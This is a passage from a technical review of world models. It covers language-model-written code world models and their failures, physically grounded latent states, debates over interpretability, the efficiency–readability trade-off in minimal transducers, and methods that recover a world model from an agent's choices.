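Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues applied this idea to games in 2025. A language model receives a game's rules and some recorded play, and writes functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, detect the end of the game and give the result. The system runs the program on the recorded moves and returns any errors to the language model for correction. A conventional search algorithm then uses the finished program to look ahead and choose moves. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), Aguilar Martín reproduced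 the basic result with small language models. In Connect Four, search using a program written by one of these models won 29 of 30 games against the same model choosing its moves directly. The experiment cost about 14 cents in language model fees.

One long program becomes hard to write as the environment grows. PoE-World, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work among many small programs, each of which explains one behaviour of the environment. A separate model combines them using weights learned from data. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, note that this allows world models of thousands of lines, because the language model never has to write everything at once. A reader can follow each small program, but also needs the learned weights to know what the combined model will predict.

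### Readable programs with the wrong physics

Bai and Xiong tested six earlier methods for writing code world models, including PoE-World and the method of Lehrach and colleagues, with three language models. One task involved a flat robot arm with two links. The recorded state contained the angles of both joints and the position of the fingertip, which follows from the angles:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

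y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the links. None of the 17 programs that loaded used a sine or cosine. They moved the fingertip directly, as if it were not attached to the arm. Such a program can look accurate over one step, because the fingertip moves so little that even a wrong law leaves a small error, but the errors become obvious over a rollout. In one 40-step test, the best program of this kind left the fingertip almost still while the real one moved along an arc. Of the 18 combinations of method and language model, 13 did no better on this task than a program that always predicts no change.

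Bai and Xiong's own system, VisualPatchWorld, separates the form of the law from its constants. It asks a language model for six programs that differ in structure, fits each program's constants numerically, and keeps the program with the lowest error on five-step rollouts not used for fitting. With the language model Qwen3.5, every run selected the correct equations, and in the run whose program they printed, the link lengths were within 3 percent of the true values. Qwen3-Coder did not propose the correct equations, and fitting the constants could not fix the wrong ones. It succeeded only after the researchers had it list 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it saw any task.

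A model can have the right equations and still be incomplete. Two runs produced programs with the same law and nearly identical constants, but only one program limited how far the elbow could bend. Adding the limit to the program that lacked it raised its success rate to the maximum, and removing it from the other lowered that program's rate to 83 percent. The recorded movements rarely reached the limit, so the two programs had nearly the same error on held-out data. But the planner searches for actions that seem to work in the model, and without the limit it could choose angles that the real arm cannot reach.

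VisualPatchWorld's final version includes a revision stage that reads such limits from the data and gives the language model tested components for handling contact between objects. Using only camera images, it succeeded on 87.6 percent of attempts across four tasks, compared with 85.8 percent for LeWorldModel. On the hardest task, pushing a T-shaped block to a target position, it succeeded on 76 percent of attempts, compared with 96 percent for LeWorldModel. Purpose-built tools also helped the readable program by turning each image into named positions and angles, so it did not have to find its own variables.

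### Accurate programs that lose

The missing elbow limit is an example of a more general problem that Aguilar Martín studied in July 2026. Developers usually accept a code world model once it correctly predicts every move in a sample of random games, but skilled players reach different positions than random players do.

Aguilar Martín showed this with a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Under an added tie-break rule, the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Games between random players usually end with the capture of a general long before that. Without the tie-break, 43 percent of games between search-based players reached the limit, compared with 3 percent of random games. The tie-break decided only 2.5 percent of random games.

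Aguilar Martín isolated the value of the rule by giving one player a hand-written program without it. With draws counted as half a win, that player scored 40.4 percent against an opponent with the full rules, while two players with the full rules scored close to 50 percent against each other. The program was more than 98 percent accurate on the positions its own search visited, but the few it got wrong decided games. A language model also wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the accuracy check, and those nine did worse than the hand-written program, scoring 34.5 percent.

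Whether a faulty program passes depends on the luck of the sample. If a rule affects a fraction r of random games and the check uses N of them, the chance that none of them involves the rule is (1 − r)^N. For the tie-break and a sample of 40 games, this is 0.975^40, or about 36 percent. Multiplying it by the performance lost when the rule is missing gives the expected harm:

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

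Leaving out a rule does little harm if the rule is common, because the check catches the omission, or if the rule never matters in skilled play. The dangerous omissions are rules that rarely come up in random games but matter in skilled ones. Ten of the 20 programs written from incomplete rules had a sample that included a game decided by the tie-break, and all ten failed the check.

A larger sample makes the omission easier to detect, but it did not help the language models repair it. With samples of 40, 120 and 200 games, two GPT-5.4 models wrote 20 programs each per sample size, and none of the programs contained the tie-break. Supplying 54 real examples of the rule did not help either. Once Aguilar Martín stated the rule in words, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt. This suggests that the models were translating rules into code rather than inferring them from evidence,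 though stronger models may do better. Readability is also of limited help here, since only a reader who already knows the tie-break would notice that the program lacks it.

A better check would use the positions that a planner reaches. Aguilar Martín tested this in Beacon, a small game with hidden information, using a deliberately faulty program. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

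### Variables tied to physical quantities

Peper and colleagues want readable latent states for robots and vehicles, where programs may be too rigid and nobody can list all the rules. The first of their four principles is to divide the latent state into parts with different jobs, each with its own encoder. A driving model might have one part for the car's own motion and fixed surroundings, one for interactions with other road users, and one for everything else that matters. They accept that the last part will be uninterpretable.

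The second principle is that the latent state should change when the meaning of an image changes, and only then. If f is a change to the image and g is the corresponding change to the latent state, training penalises

‖h(f(x)) − g(h(x))‖²

where h is the encoder and x the image. For the pendulum, rotating the picture by ten degrees should add ten degrees to the angle, and dimming the picture should leave the latent state as it was. An expert has to choose these pairs of changes.

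According to the third principle, training should use whatever information about the physical state is available. Exact measurements are best, but a rough range for a position also helps. So does the assumption that objects move smoothly, which becomes a penalty on

‖p(t) − 2p(t+1) + p(t+2)‖²

where p is position. The expression is zero when an object moves at constant velocity and grows when its velocity changes abruptly.

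The fourth principle is to generate different parts of the predicted image with separate, smaller decoders, so that engineers can verify each one by itself.

Peper and colleagues tested the principles on two simple simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each of the first three reduced the error in predicting the physical state, although the first did so mainly over longer rollouts. Physical structure therefore improved the predictions in these tests. The fourth principle, splitting the decoder into three, raised the average image error from 0.029 to 0.052 for the cart and from 0.188 to 0.306 for the spacecraft. They describe the image quality as comparable, which is fair for the cart, but for the spacecraft a measure of similarity to the real image fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The three decoders together were much smaller than the original, so the experiment does not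 show how much of the loss came from the split itself.

The experiments also don't show that the whole latent state became readable. It contained 64 numbers, and in the baseline only the first few had a physical meaning. If the unlabelled numbers also carry information about position, the transition model may use them instead of the labelled ones. Testing this would require intervening on the model's internals, as it would for an ordinary network.

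### The dispute over labels

Wentworth doubts that symbolic models deserve their reputation for being interpretable. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he considers a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which makes the pavement wet, and wetness makes it slippery. The diagram's readability depends on English words that a person supplied, and nothing in the diagram determines what counts as a sprinkler. If an algorithm had generated the variables from data, they would have had no labels, and people would have to work out what each one tracked, as they do with a neural network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* had already questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

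The designs in this section support part of the argument. When Andreoni and colleagues removed the restriction on their rules, the encoder's outputs still had names such as "agent" and "wall" but no longer matched the agent or the walls. In the robot-arm program that Bai and Xiong print, variables called "arm.x" and "arm.y" hold joint angles, so a reader who trusted the names would mistake them for coordinates.

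When a system invents its own symbols, people have to work out afterwards what they mean. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes logical rules as it explores a grid with lava. It reached the goal on its second attempt, while a standard neural agent needed 129, and its model settled at 43 rules. Its invented concepts have labels such as p2 and p5. The researchers drew them on a map of the grid and concluded that p2 meant moving and p5 meant moving into lava. Interpreting concepts this way is manageable with 43 rules. The agent was also given symbolic descriptions of the grid, so it did not have to recognise anything in an image.

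Readers of Wentworth's post replied that he had overstated the case. One objected that nobody had claimed symbolic systems were perfectly interpretable, and that a person's wrong label should be easier to fix than one from an opaque process. The response was that the comparison must be between models of similar capability. People can label a small model that they write by hand, but a symbolic model able to match deep learning would have to generate most of its own structure. Another reader accepted this and concluded that interpreting learned probabilistic models differs from interpreting neural networks only in difficulty. A further reply was that modellers can restrict a learning system to structures that make sense to people. This may work for how furniture is built from parts, for example, but perhaps not for low-level visual patterns.

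With labels, a tester knows what to check, an advantage missing from the argument. Andreoni and colleagues could measure whether the "agent" label matched the agent without first searching for a variable that might represent it.

### Whether a readable model can be large enough

The same discussion covered a saying attributed to the essayist Gwern: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." Even some who sympathised thought it was an exaggeration, since there are useful small, readable models, such as a program that recognises handwritten characters. One suggested the weaker claim that such models are too simple to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence.

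The main counterexamples were large systems built by people, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan rendering software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. No one person fully understands any of them, but teams can read, test and extend them. The participant who gave these examples conceded that automatic methods for writing such programs were at an early stage. The reply was that a program covering everything an intelligent system needs to know, from the usual colour of tyres to which inequality to try in a proof, might be no more readable than a network.

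Automatic programming has advanced a great deal since then, and size is now a practical question. Poesia and Sampaio had language models write small functions that measure features of a chess position, such as the balance of pieces, and combined them in decision trees. A single model could use up to 50,000 lines of code. A chess player could understand most of the functions one at a time, but explaining one evaluation means tracing how hundreds of them interact.

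Some researchers look for a compromise, such as weight-sparse transformers, in which training removes most of the connections. According to the online post *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, light pressure towards sparsity or symbolic programs leaves a system about as messy as before and heavy pressure cripples it, though careful adjustment might find a useful point in between. The Concept-Grounded World Model is close to the heavy-pressure extreme, since its rules are fully readable but it can't learn new ones. The proposals of Peper and colleagues are nearer the light-pressure extreme, because they leave room for an unlabelled remainder that may perform much of the computation.

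## The view that efficiency and readability pull apart

Better methods may make it easier to find the rules that the readable models in the previous section needed. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) argue that one conflict between efficiency and readability would remain however good the methods became. They show mathematically that in some environments, no one could observe or simulate any of the states of the smallest exact world model.

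The paper is about a world model that people build to test an AI agent before releasing it. Accurate simulations are expensive, so it is useful to know how small one can be without the agent being able to tell it from the real environment. (The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat, which can't tell it has no body because a computer sends it convincing signals.) The same mathematics covers models that an agent learns for itself.

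### One interface, many world models

A simulation for testing a household robot can leave out the far side of the planet, because nothing there affects what the robot senses. All that matters is the interface, the statistical relation between the agent's action sequences and the outcomes it observes. With a for actions and y for outcomes, the interface consists of the probabilities

p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t)

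for runs of every length. Rosas and colleagues assume that no outcome depends on a later action.

An interface is too large to store as a plain table. With two possible actions and two possible outcomes, a table for runs of 20 steps would already have about a trillion entries. A world model avoids the table by adding a state, s, that carries information from one moment to the next. Once the current state and action are known, earlier events must not improve predictions of the outcome. Later actions must also have no effect on the state.

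The world models that are easiest to run are transducers, machines with a memory that turn actions into outcomes. At each step a transducer in state s receives an action a, and with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s) it produces the outcome y and moves to the state s′. The probability of a whole run is a product of such steps:

p(s₀) × κ(y₀, s₁ | a₀, s₀) × κ(y₁, s₂ | a₁, s₁) × …

Summing this product over all possible state sequences gives the interface. Every interface has at least one transducer, because a complete record of past actions and outcomes can serve as the state. Rosas and colleagues compare that model to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget anything. Most interfaces have many other transducers, and an evaluator can choose among them according to purpose.

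### Merging equivalent states

One of their examples is a robot with a deck of cards. At each step it either moves the top card to the back or shuffles the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The most literal model uses the exact order of the cards as its state, which gives about 8 × 10⁶⁷ states for a standard deck. But two orders with the same pattern of red and black always look the same to the robot. Merging them leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, a reduction by a factor of more than 10⁵³.

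Researchers call this kind of merging bisimulation. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they produce each outcome with the same probability and then lead to the same group of merged states with the same probability. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states never changes the interface. Merging also keeps the model readable, since each new state is a group of old ones.

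However, merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. The states can be described by a table with one row for each state and one column for each sequence of actions and outcomes. Each entry is the probability of those outcomes if the agent takes those actions from that state. Merging can remove a row only if it is identical to another, so it keeps any unique row that equals a combination of others, such as the sum of two rows minus a third.

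The canonical dimension, d, is the number of rows that remain after all such redundancy is removed (in linear algebra, the rank of the table). If d equals the number of states, no transducer with fewer states can produce the same interface, so the readable model is already the smallest and efficiency doesn't conflict with readability. The two conflict when d is lower than the number of states and no ordinary transducer with only d states can produce the same interface. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary transducer.

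### A coin with a negative side

Ordinary models can't exploit a row that equals two others minus a third, because doing so would require a negative probability. Rosas and colleagues therefore allow quasi-probabilities, which still add up to 1 but may be negative.

Suppose a coin has three sides, A, B and C, with weights of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1. No real coin could have these weights, since a probability can't be negative. But suppose an observer never sees the coin and may ask only one question after each toss, either "Was it A?" or "Was it B?". The answer to the first is yes with probability 0.5 and no with probability 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The answer to the second is yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The answers to either question could come from an ordinary coin, but no ordinary three-sided coin could give both sets of answers, because A and B would together come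 up 110 percent of the time.

### A box with two switches

A box with two hidden switches shows how negative weights can make a world model smaller. This example is not from *AI in a vat* and is small enough to check by hand. A user can set the switches to any of four positions, written (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), where 1 means up. The user can then test one switch. The test reveals whether that switch is up and resets both to (0,0), so the user cannot test both switches on the same setting.

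| Position | Any result at all | Test of switch 1 shows "up" | Test of switch 2 shows "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so merging can't remove any of the four states. Yet the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first:

(1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1) − (0,0)

Longer sequences of actions add no new information, because every test and every new setting erases the old position. The canonical dimension is therefore 3. A model can drop the state (1,1) and represent it with weights of 1 on (1,0), 1 on (0,1) and −1 on (0,0). For a test of switch 1, these weights give 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which is correct.

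A model with ordinary probabilities needs all four states. After the user sets the box to (1,1), a test of either switch is certain to show "up". If several hidden states are possible, the model's prediction is an average over them, and an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if each of them is 1. So every state the model could be in must predict "up" for both switches. The same reasoning applies to the other three positions, and no state can represent two positions. The strange coin is equivalent to this box. If switch 1 is up with probability 0.5 and switch 2 with probability 0.6, the weights on (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1.

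Rosas and colleagues call a model with such weights a generalised transducer. It computes the interface as

p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, …, a_t) = uᵀ A(y_t | a_t) … A(y₀ | a₀) v

where v holds the starting weights, each matrix A updates them for one action and outcome, and u combines the final weights into a single number. Individual entries may be negative, but the result is always an ordinary probability. A model of this kind with a finite number of states can always shrink to its canonical dimension, and a standard matrix calculation finds the smaller version.

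An evaluator could still test an agent in the smaller model, because a program can calculate the probability of each outcome and draw one at random. But the model no longer describes a world that moves from one state to another. After the user sets the box to (1,1), the model's weights on the three remaining positions don't correspond to any position the switches could be in. This is why Rosas and colleagues call such models opaque and conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

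In the box, the trade-off is one extra state, but it can be far larger. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) cites a system constructed by Herbert Jaeger. Three numbers can describe this system if negative parameters are allowed, but no model with finitely many ordinary hidden states can reproduce it.

### Compact models made of predictions

The box also suggests a reply, because reversible mixing, as in the pendulum example, can turn its three hard-to-interpret weights into numbers that people understand. These are the chance that a test of switch 1 shows "up", the same chance for switch 2, and a third number that is always 1. The state no longer contains negative weights, and anyone can check the new numbers by experiment.

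In a predictive state representation, the state is a list of predictions about "core tests". Each prediction is the probability of certain outcomes if the agent takes certain actions. Singh and colleagues prove that any system of linear dimension k, a measure of complexity closely related to the canonical dimension, needs exactly k core tests. The rules that update the predictions may still contain negative numbers. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives this as the intuitive reason why such models can describe more systems than models with ordinary hidden states can.

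The smallest model of this kind is therefore unreadable only by the standard of Rosas and colleagues, which requires a sequence of possible world states behind the outcomes. Its state can be read as a set of answers to what-if questions, though its rules may still be hard to follow. Singh and colleagues discuss a system with five positions in a row. One action, "float", moves the system left or right at random and always shows 0. The other, "reset", returns it to the right-hand end and shows 1 only if it was already there. This description is easy to understand. In the version made of predictions, however, one of the core predictions is the probability that four floats and a reset will end with a 1, and the rule for updating it adds and subtracts earlier predictions with weights such as 0.75 and −0.0625.

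Rosas and colleagues measure size by the number of states, or by the number of weights in a model that combines them linearly. This suits a simulator that stores its transitions in tables, but a neural network can use nonlinear rules and combine a few numbers in many ways. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits, only one of which is visible. The agent can rotate the ring in either direction or flip the visible bit. Models with hidden states need 2ᵏ states, and linear predictive models need 2ᵏ core tests, but a nonlinear predictive model needs only k + 1. For 20 bits, that is 21 numbers instead of more than a million. The obvious readable description, with one number for each bit, needs only 20. Likewise, a neural network could represent the box with two numbers, one for each switch. The most compact description for a network may therefore also be an easy one to read.

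### Belief states and the smallest predictive model

Rosas and colleagues propose another readable alternative, which they call a predictive model. It keeps ordinary probabilities and limits the state to what an observer could work out from past actions and outcomes.

One way to build it is to start from any transducer and replace its hidden state with a belief state, which assigns a probability b(s) to each hidden state. After each action and outcome, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

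b′(s′) = (1/Z) Σₛ κ(y, s′ | a, s) b(s)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the old belief, the action and the outcome fully determine the new belief, anyone with a record of the run can follow the model's state. The model also has the same interface as the transducer it came from.

In the card example, suppose the robot has seen 10 red and 5 black cards since the last shuffle. The chance that the next card is red is (26 − 10)/(52 − 15), or about 43 percent. Rosas and colleagues say the robot needs to remember only these two counts, which would reduce the model to a few hundred states. But the counts are enough only for the first pass through the deck. After that, the cards repeat in the same order, so a robot that had remembered the order of the colours could predict every colour. A complete predictive model must therefore store the order from the start.

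Belief states are often wasteful, because different beliefs can lead to the same predictions. Suppose one fair coin toss sets the box to (0,0) or (1,1), and another sets a second box to (1,0) or (0,1). The two beliefs have no position in common. Yet in both boxes each switch is up with probability 0.5, and any test resets both switches, so no experiment could distinguish the boxes and the two beliefs can be merged.

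Merging everything that makes no difference to prediction produces the ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer), which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield introduced in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). Its states are groups of histories. Two histories, h and h′, belong to the same group if

p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every possible sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that any predictive model, once merged as far as possible, turns into the ε-transducer, apart from the names of its states. It is therefore the unique smallest predictive model of its interface.

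This uniqueness helps in interpreting agents. Two agents with the same interface may explain their observations by different hidden causes, but if both predict as well as possible and ignore distinctions that make no difference to their predictions, they will have equivalent states. In principle, an analyst could calculate these states before examining an agent's internals and then know what to look for. The result resembles Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents, except that the ε-transducer always exists. Like that theorem, it doesn't determine how a network will encode the states. The states also need not match human concepts, because a group of histories with the same consequences may have no name in any language.

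### How large the predictive model can be

If the user's settings are the only source of change, the ε-transducer of the box has four states, one more than the smallest generalised transducer. For many systems, the ε-transducer has infinitely many states, even when an ordinary model with hidden states has only a few. This is because simulating a random process is easier than predicting it. A simulator needs to be in only one state at a time and can draw the next one at random, while a predictor has to track the probability of each state because it can't observe which one the process is in.

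Mess3, a standard test process without actions, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each new symbol shifts the predictor's belief about the hidden state, so ten symbols can lead to as many as 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different beliefs, and the number keeps growing with each symbol. Plotted on a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state, the beliefs form a fractal. According to *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017), perfectly predicting most random processes requires uncountably many features. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) notes that the version of the ε-transducer without actions needs less memory than any other predictive model, and that even this minimum can be infinite.

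In practice a predictor has to round its beliefs. Alexandra Jurgens and James Crutchfield, in *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), measure how quickly the memory requirement grows as the rounding becomes finer. If beliefs are accurate to within δ, the memory needed is roughly

D × log₂(1/δ) bits

where D is a dimension that need not be a whole number. If D is 1.5, for instance, each halving of the error costs another 1.5 bits. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* found that approximate beliefs can predict substantially better than the common alternative of remembering only the last few observations.

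A neural network can represent Mess3's infinitely many possible beliefs with two numbers, because each belief is a point on a triangle. The difficulty depends on how precisely the network must store them.

### Running a model backwards

Predictive models start from the past and ask what will happen. After an accident in a simulation, an evaluator may want to start from the bad outcome and ask what led to it. Rosas and colleagues call this reverse interpretability, and they work out which transducers can run backwards. A reversible transducer has a second rule, which takes a state and the action that led to it and gives the probabilities of the previous state and the outcome:

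κᴿ(y, s | a, s′) = κ(y, s′ | a, s) × P(s | a) / P(s′ | a)

Here P(s | a) is the probability that the world was in state s before the action, and P(s′ | a) is the probability that it was in state s′ afterwards. The formula always produces valid probabilities, but running it step by step reproduces the original interface only if, given the later state and the action between the two states, the agent's other actions give the evaluator no further information about the earlier state.

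Models without actions always meet this condition, as do models without memory. Reversible models, in which a state and the action that led to it determine the previous state, also meet it. The frictionless pendulum is reversible because its present motion and the last torque determine how it was moving a moment ago. Shuffling makes the robot's deck irreversible because it destroys the order of the cards. If the robot could move the back card to the top instead of shuffling, it could undo either of its actions, and the model would be reversible.

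The box with two switches also fails. A test leaves both switches down, whatever their position was before. The user's earlier setting would reveal that position, but the backward rule uses only the last action. A channel whose outcome at each step repeats the previous action fails too, because if it ran backwards, each outcome would depend on an action that had not yet happened.

These failures are less serious for an investigation than they may appear. Rosas and colleagues also show that any transducer can run backwards if the calculation may use the whole sequence of actions, which an evaluator would normally have logged. The evaluator could also calculate a retrodictive belief, the probability of each starting state given everything that happened later. Suppose all four positions of the box were equally likely at the start, and a test of switch 1 then showed "up". The box is now certainly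 at (0,0), but it must have started at (1,0) or (1,1), each with probability 0.5. The same calculation could identify starting conditions that tend to end badly for an agent. However, retrodictive beliefs can't always generate the original interface, so they may not work as a simulator.

A generalised transducer is badly suited to tracing causes because it has no sequence of real states to trace back. Rosas and colleagues therefore recommend generalised transducers for testing with little computation, the ε-transducer for studying what an agent could learn, and reversible or retrodictive models for tracing causes.

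### From exact models to trained networks

All of these theorems require a model to reproduce its interface exactly. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work, so a model that is allowed a small error might still be both compact and readable. The argument about superposition, by contrast, tolerates some interference. A theorem about the smallest possible model applies to a trained network only if training pushes the network towards that model.

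Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, provide some evidence that it can. They trained small transformers and recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences. One of the processes was Mess3. Another, Bloch Walk, has no ordinary model with a finite number of hidden states, although the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it compactly. A third, called Moon, has no finite quantum model either, but a generalised model with three dimensions is enough. (The networks and the data were ordinary, and only the mathematics comes from quantum theory.)

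The researchers fitted a linear map from each network's internal activity to the beliefs of the compact model. They checked whether sequences with similar beliefs in the compact model also had similar beliefs according to the map. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three processes. When they fitted the activity to an ordinary model that remembered the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. Activity from untrained networks fitted the compact beliefs poorly. For Bloch Walk, the networks had enough dimensions to hold the ordinary approximation, so lack of space did not force them to use the compact form.

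This partly supports the third view, because the networks learned representations that no finite list of ordinary states could match. But it also supports people who want to read networks as they are, since a linear probe could recover those representations. The probe worked because the researchers had created the processes and knew which beliefs to look for. They did not intervene on the networks' activity to check that the networks used these representations. The processes also involved no actions, so the networks were predicting sequences rather than the effects of an agent's actions.

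Larger networks may be much bigger than the smallest model that could do the same task. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 used dozens of dimensions to represent a ball's direction of motion, although two numbers would have been enough. So a shortage of dimensions can't explain why that representation was hard to read.

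## The view that a model can be understood by asking it what-if questions

On this view, people understand a world model well enough once they can ask it what-if questions and use the answers. Someone who only wants to know what the model predicts may not care that its latent state is tangled or that some of its weights are negative. If the world model is explicit, people can ask what would happen after a given action and read the answer from a rollout. If an agent has no separate world model, they can ask what the agent would do and infer from its choices what information about the world it must have. Questioning the agent is less direct, but it can work without access to the agent's weights or internal activity.

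### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

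The proof relies on either-or goals. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot attempts whichever is more likely to work, so its choice gives information about both probabilities.

Suppose a tester wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The tester gives the agent a goal that involves trying this transition ten times, returning to s after each attempt. The agent can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

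- It starts by taking action a, and the transition then succeeds at most k times.
- It starts by taking a different action, b, and the transition then succeeds more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which outcome it is betting on. If P is 0.5 and k is 4, the chance of at most four successes is about 0.38 and the chance of more than four is about 0.62, so a perfect agent starts with b. If k is 5, the chances are reversed and it starts with a. The tester raises k from 0 to 10 and looks for the switch from b to a. The switch gives the typical number of successes, here five, which the tester divides by ten to estimate P.

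An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong value of k, but only where the two chances are close. In this example, it could not choose the worse option at k = 4 unless its failure rate were almost 40 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for an agent with failure rate δ on goals of depth n. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, this is about 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Those depths correspond to 25 and 100 attempts, so halving the error takes four times as many attempts, as it does when estimating the bias of a coin.

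Under this bound, an unreliable agent can still reveal a great deal if it can pursue long goals. With a failure rate δ of 0.9, the error is at most 0.05 at depth 2,001. But the agent need not know much about rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is 0.04, the error at depth 201 can also be about 0.01, so the agent might treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the most experienced agents' error only to 0.031, presumably because their knowledge was imperfect. Every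 agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked well on average.

These agents planned with an explicit world model they had learned by exploring. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from the agents' choices alone, but not that an agent trained without a world model would acquire one. Even in this small environment, the recovered model is a table of 2,000 probabilities. A person could run simulations with the table but would learn little by reading it.

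Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that have no explicit world model. These agents learn Q-values, estimates of the future reward that each action will bring. A single goal often reveals too little about the environment. In a maze, for example, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so the Q-value of a move can't distinguish between two equally distant squares it might lead to. Each additional goal g supplies another equation:

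Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Here r is the reward, V is the value of the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Only the transition probabilities are unknown, so with enough suitable goals the equations have a single solution.

The researchers trained one agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the world model the researchers extracted from it had an error of 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these were nearly optimal at reaching target joint velocities, although the original agent had been trained only to reach positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate extracted models.

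Letcher and colleagues also compared two agents on a simpler task, driving a car up a hill. One agent's objectives were based on position and the other's on speed. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with different objectives can encode similar models, though some of the shared error may come from the extraction method. The method also needs the agent's value estimates, which can't be read from its actions alone, and it has not been tested on very large environments.

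### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model. If two levers are equally likely to release a ball, an agent with the goal of releasing it on its next move can pull either one and be optimal, whether the chance is 1 percent or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent with only such goals put no limits on any transition probability. Their argument for world models therefore depends on goals with several steps.

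The original theorem also assumed that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed this assumption for failure rates below one half. Tossing a coin between the two options always gives an agent at least half the best possible chance of success, so the choices of an agent with a failure rate of one half may reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 100 attempts, the error bound rises from about 0.05 to 0.08.

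Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between r successes in a row and m failures in a row, which have probabilities Pʳ and (1 − P)ᵐ. If P is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21. But it prefers one success to eight failures in a row, because 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. Those two choices place P between 0.188 and 0.204.

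The result still holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. It only has to know which of the two options is more likely. The weakness is that the goals refer to true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

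### What the agent itself believes

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns the environment's real dynamics. It does not show that an agent consults a world model when it acts, or that the recovered probabilities match the agent's own expectations. If an agent knew the probabilities but planned badly, its choices would reflect only part of what it knows, though a probe of its internal activity might still find the rest. The same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, but this condition is hard to check from choices alone.

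*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent does badly at some set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, if a robot always takes the long way round, its world model may wrongly represent the short way as blocked, or the model may correctly represent it as open and the robot may plan badly.

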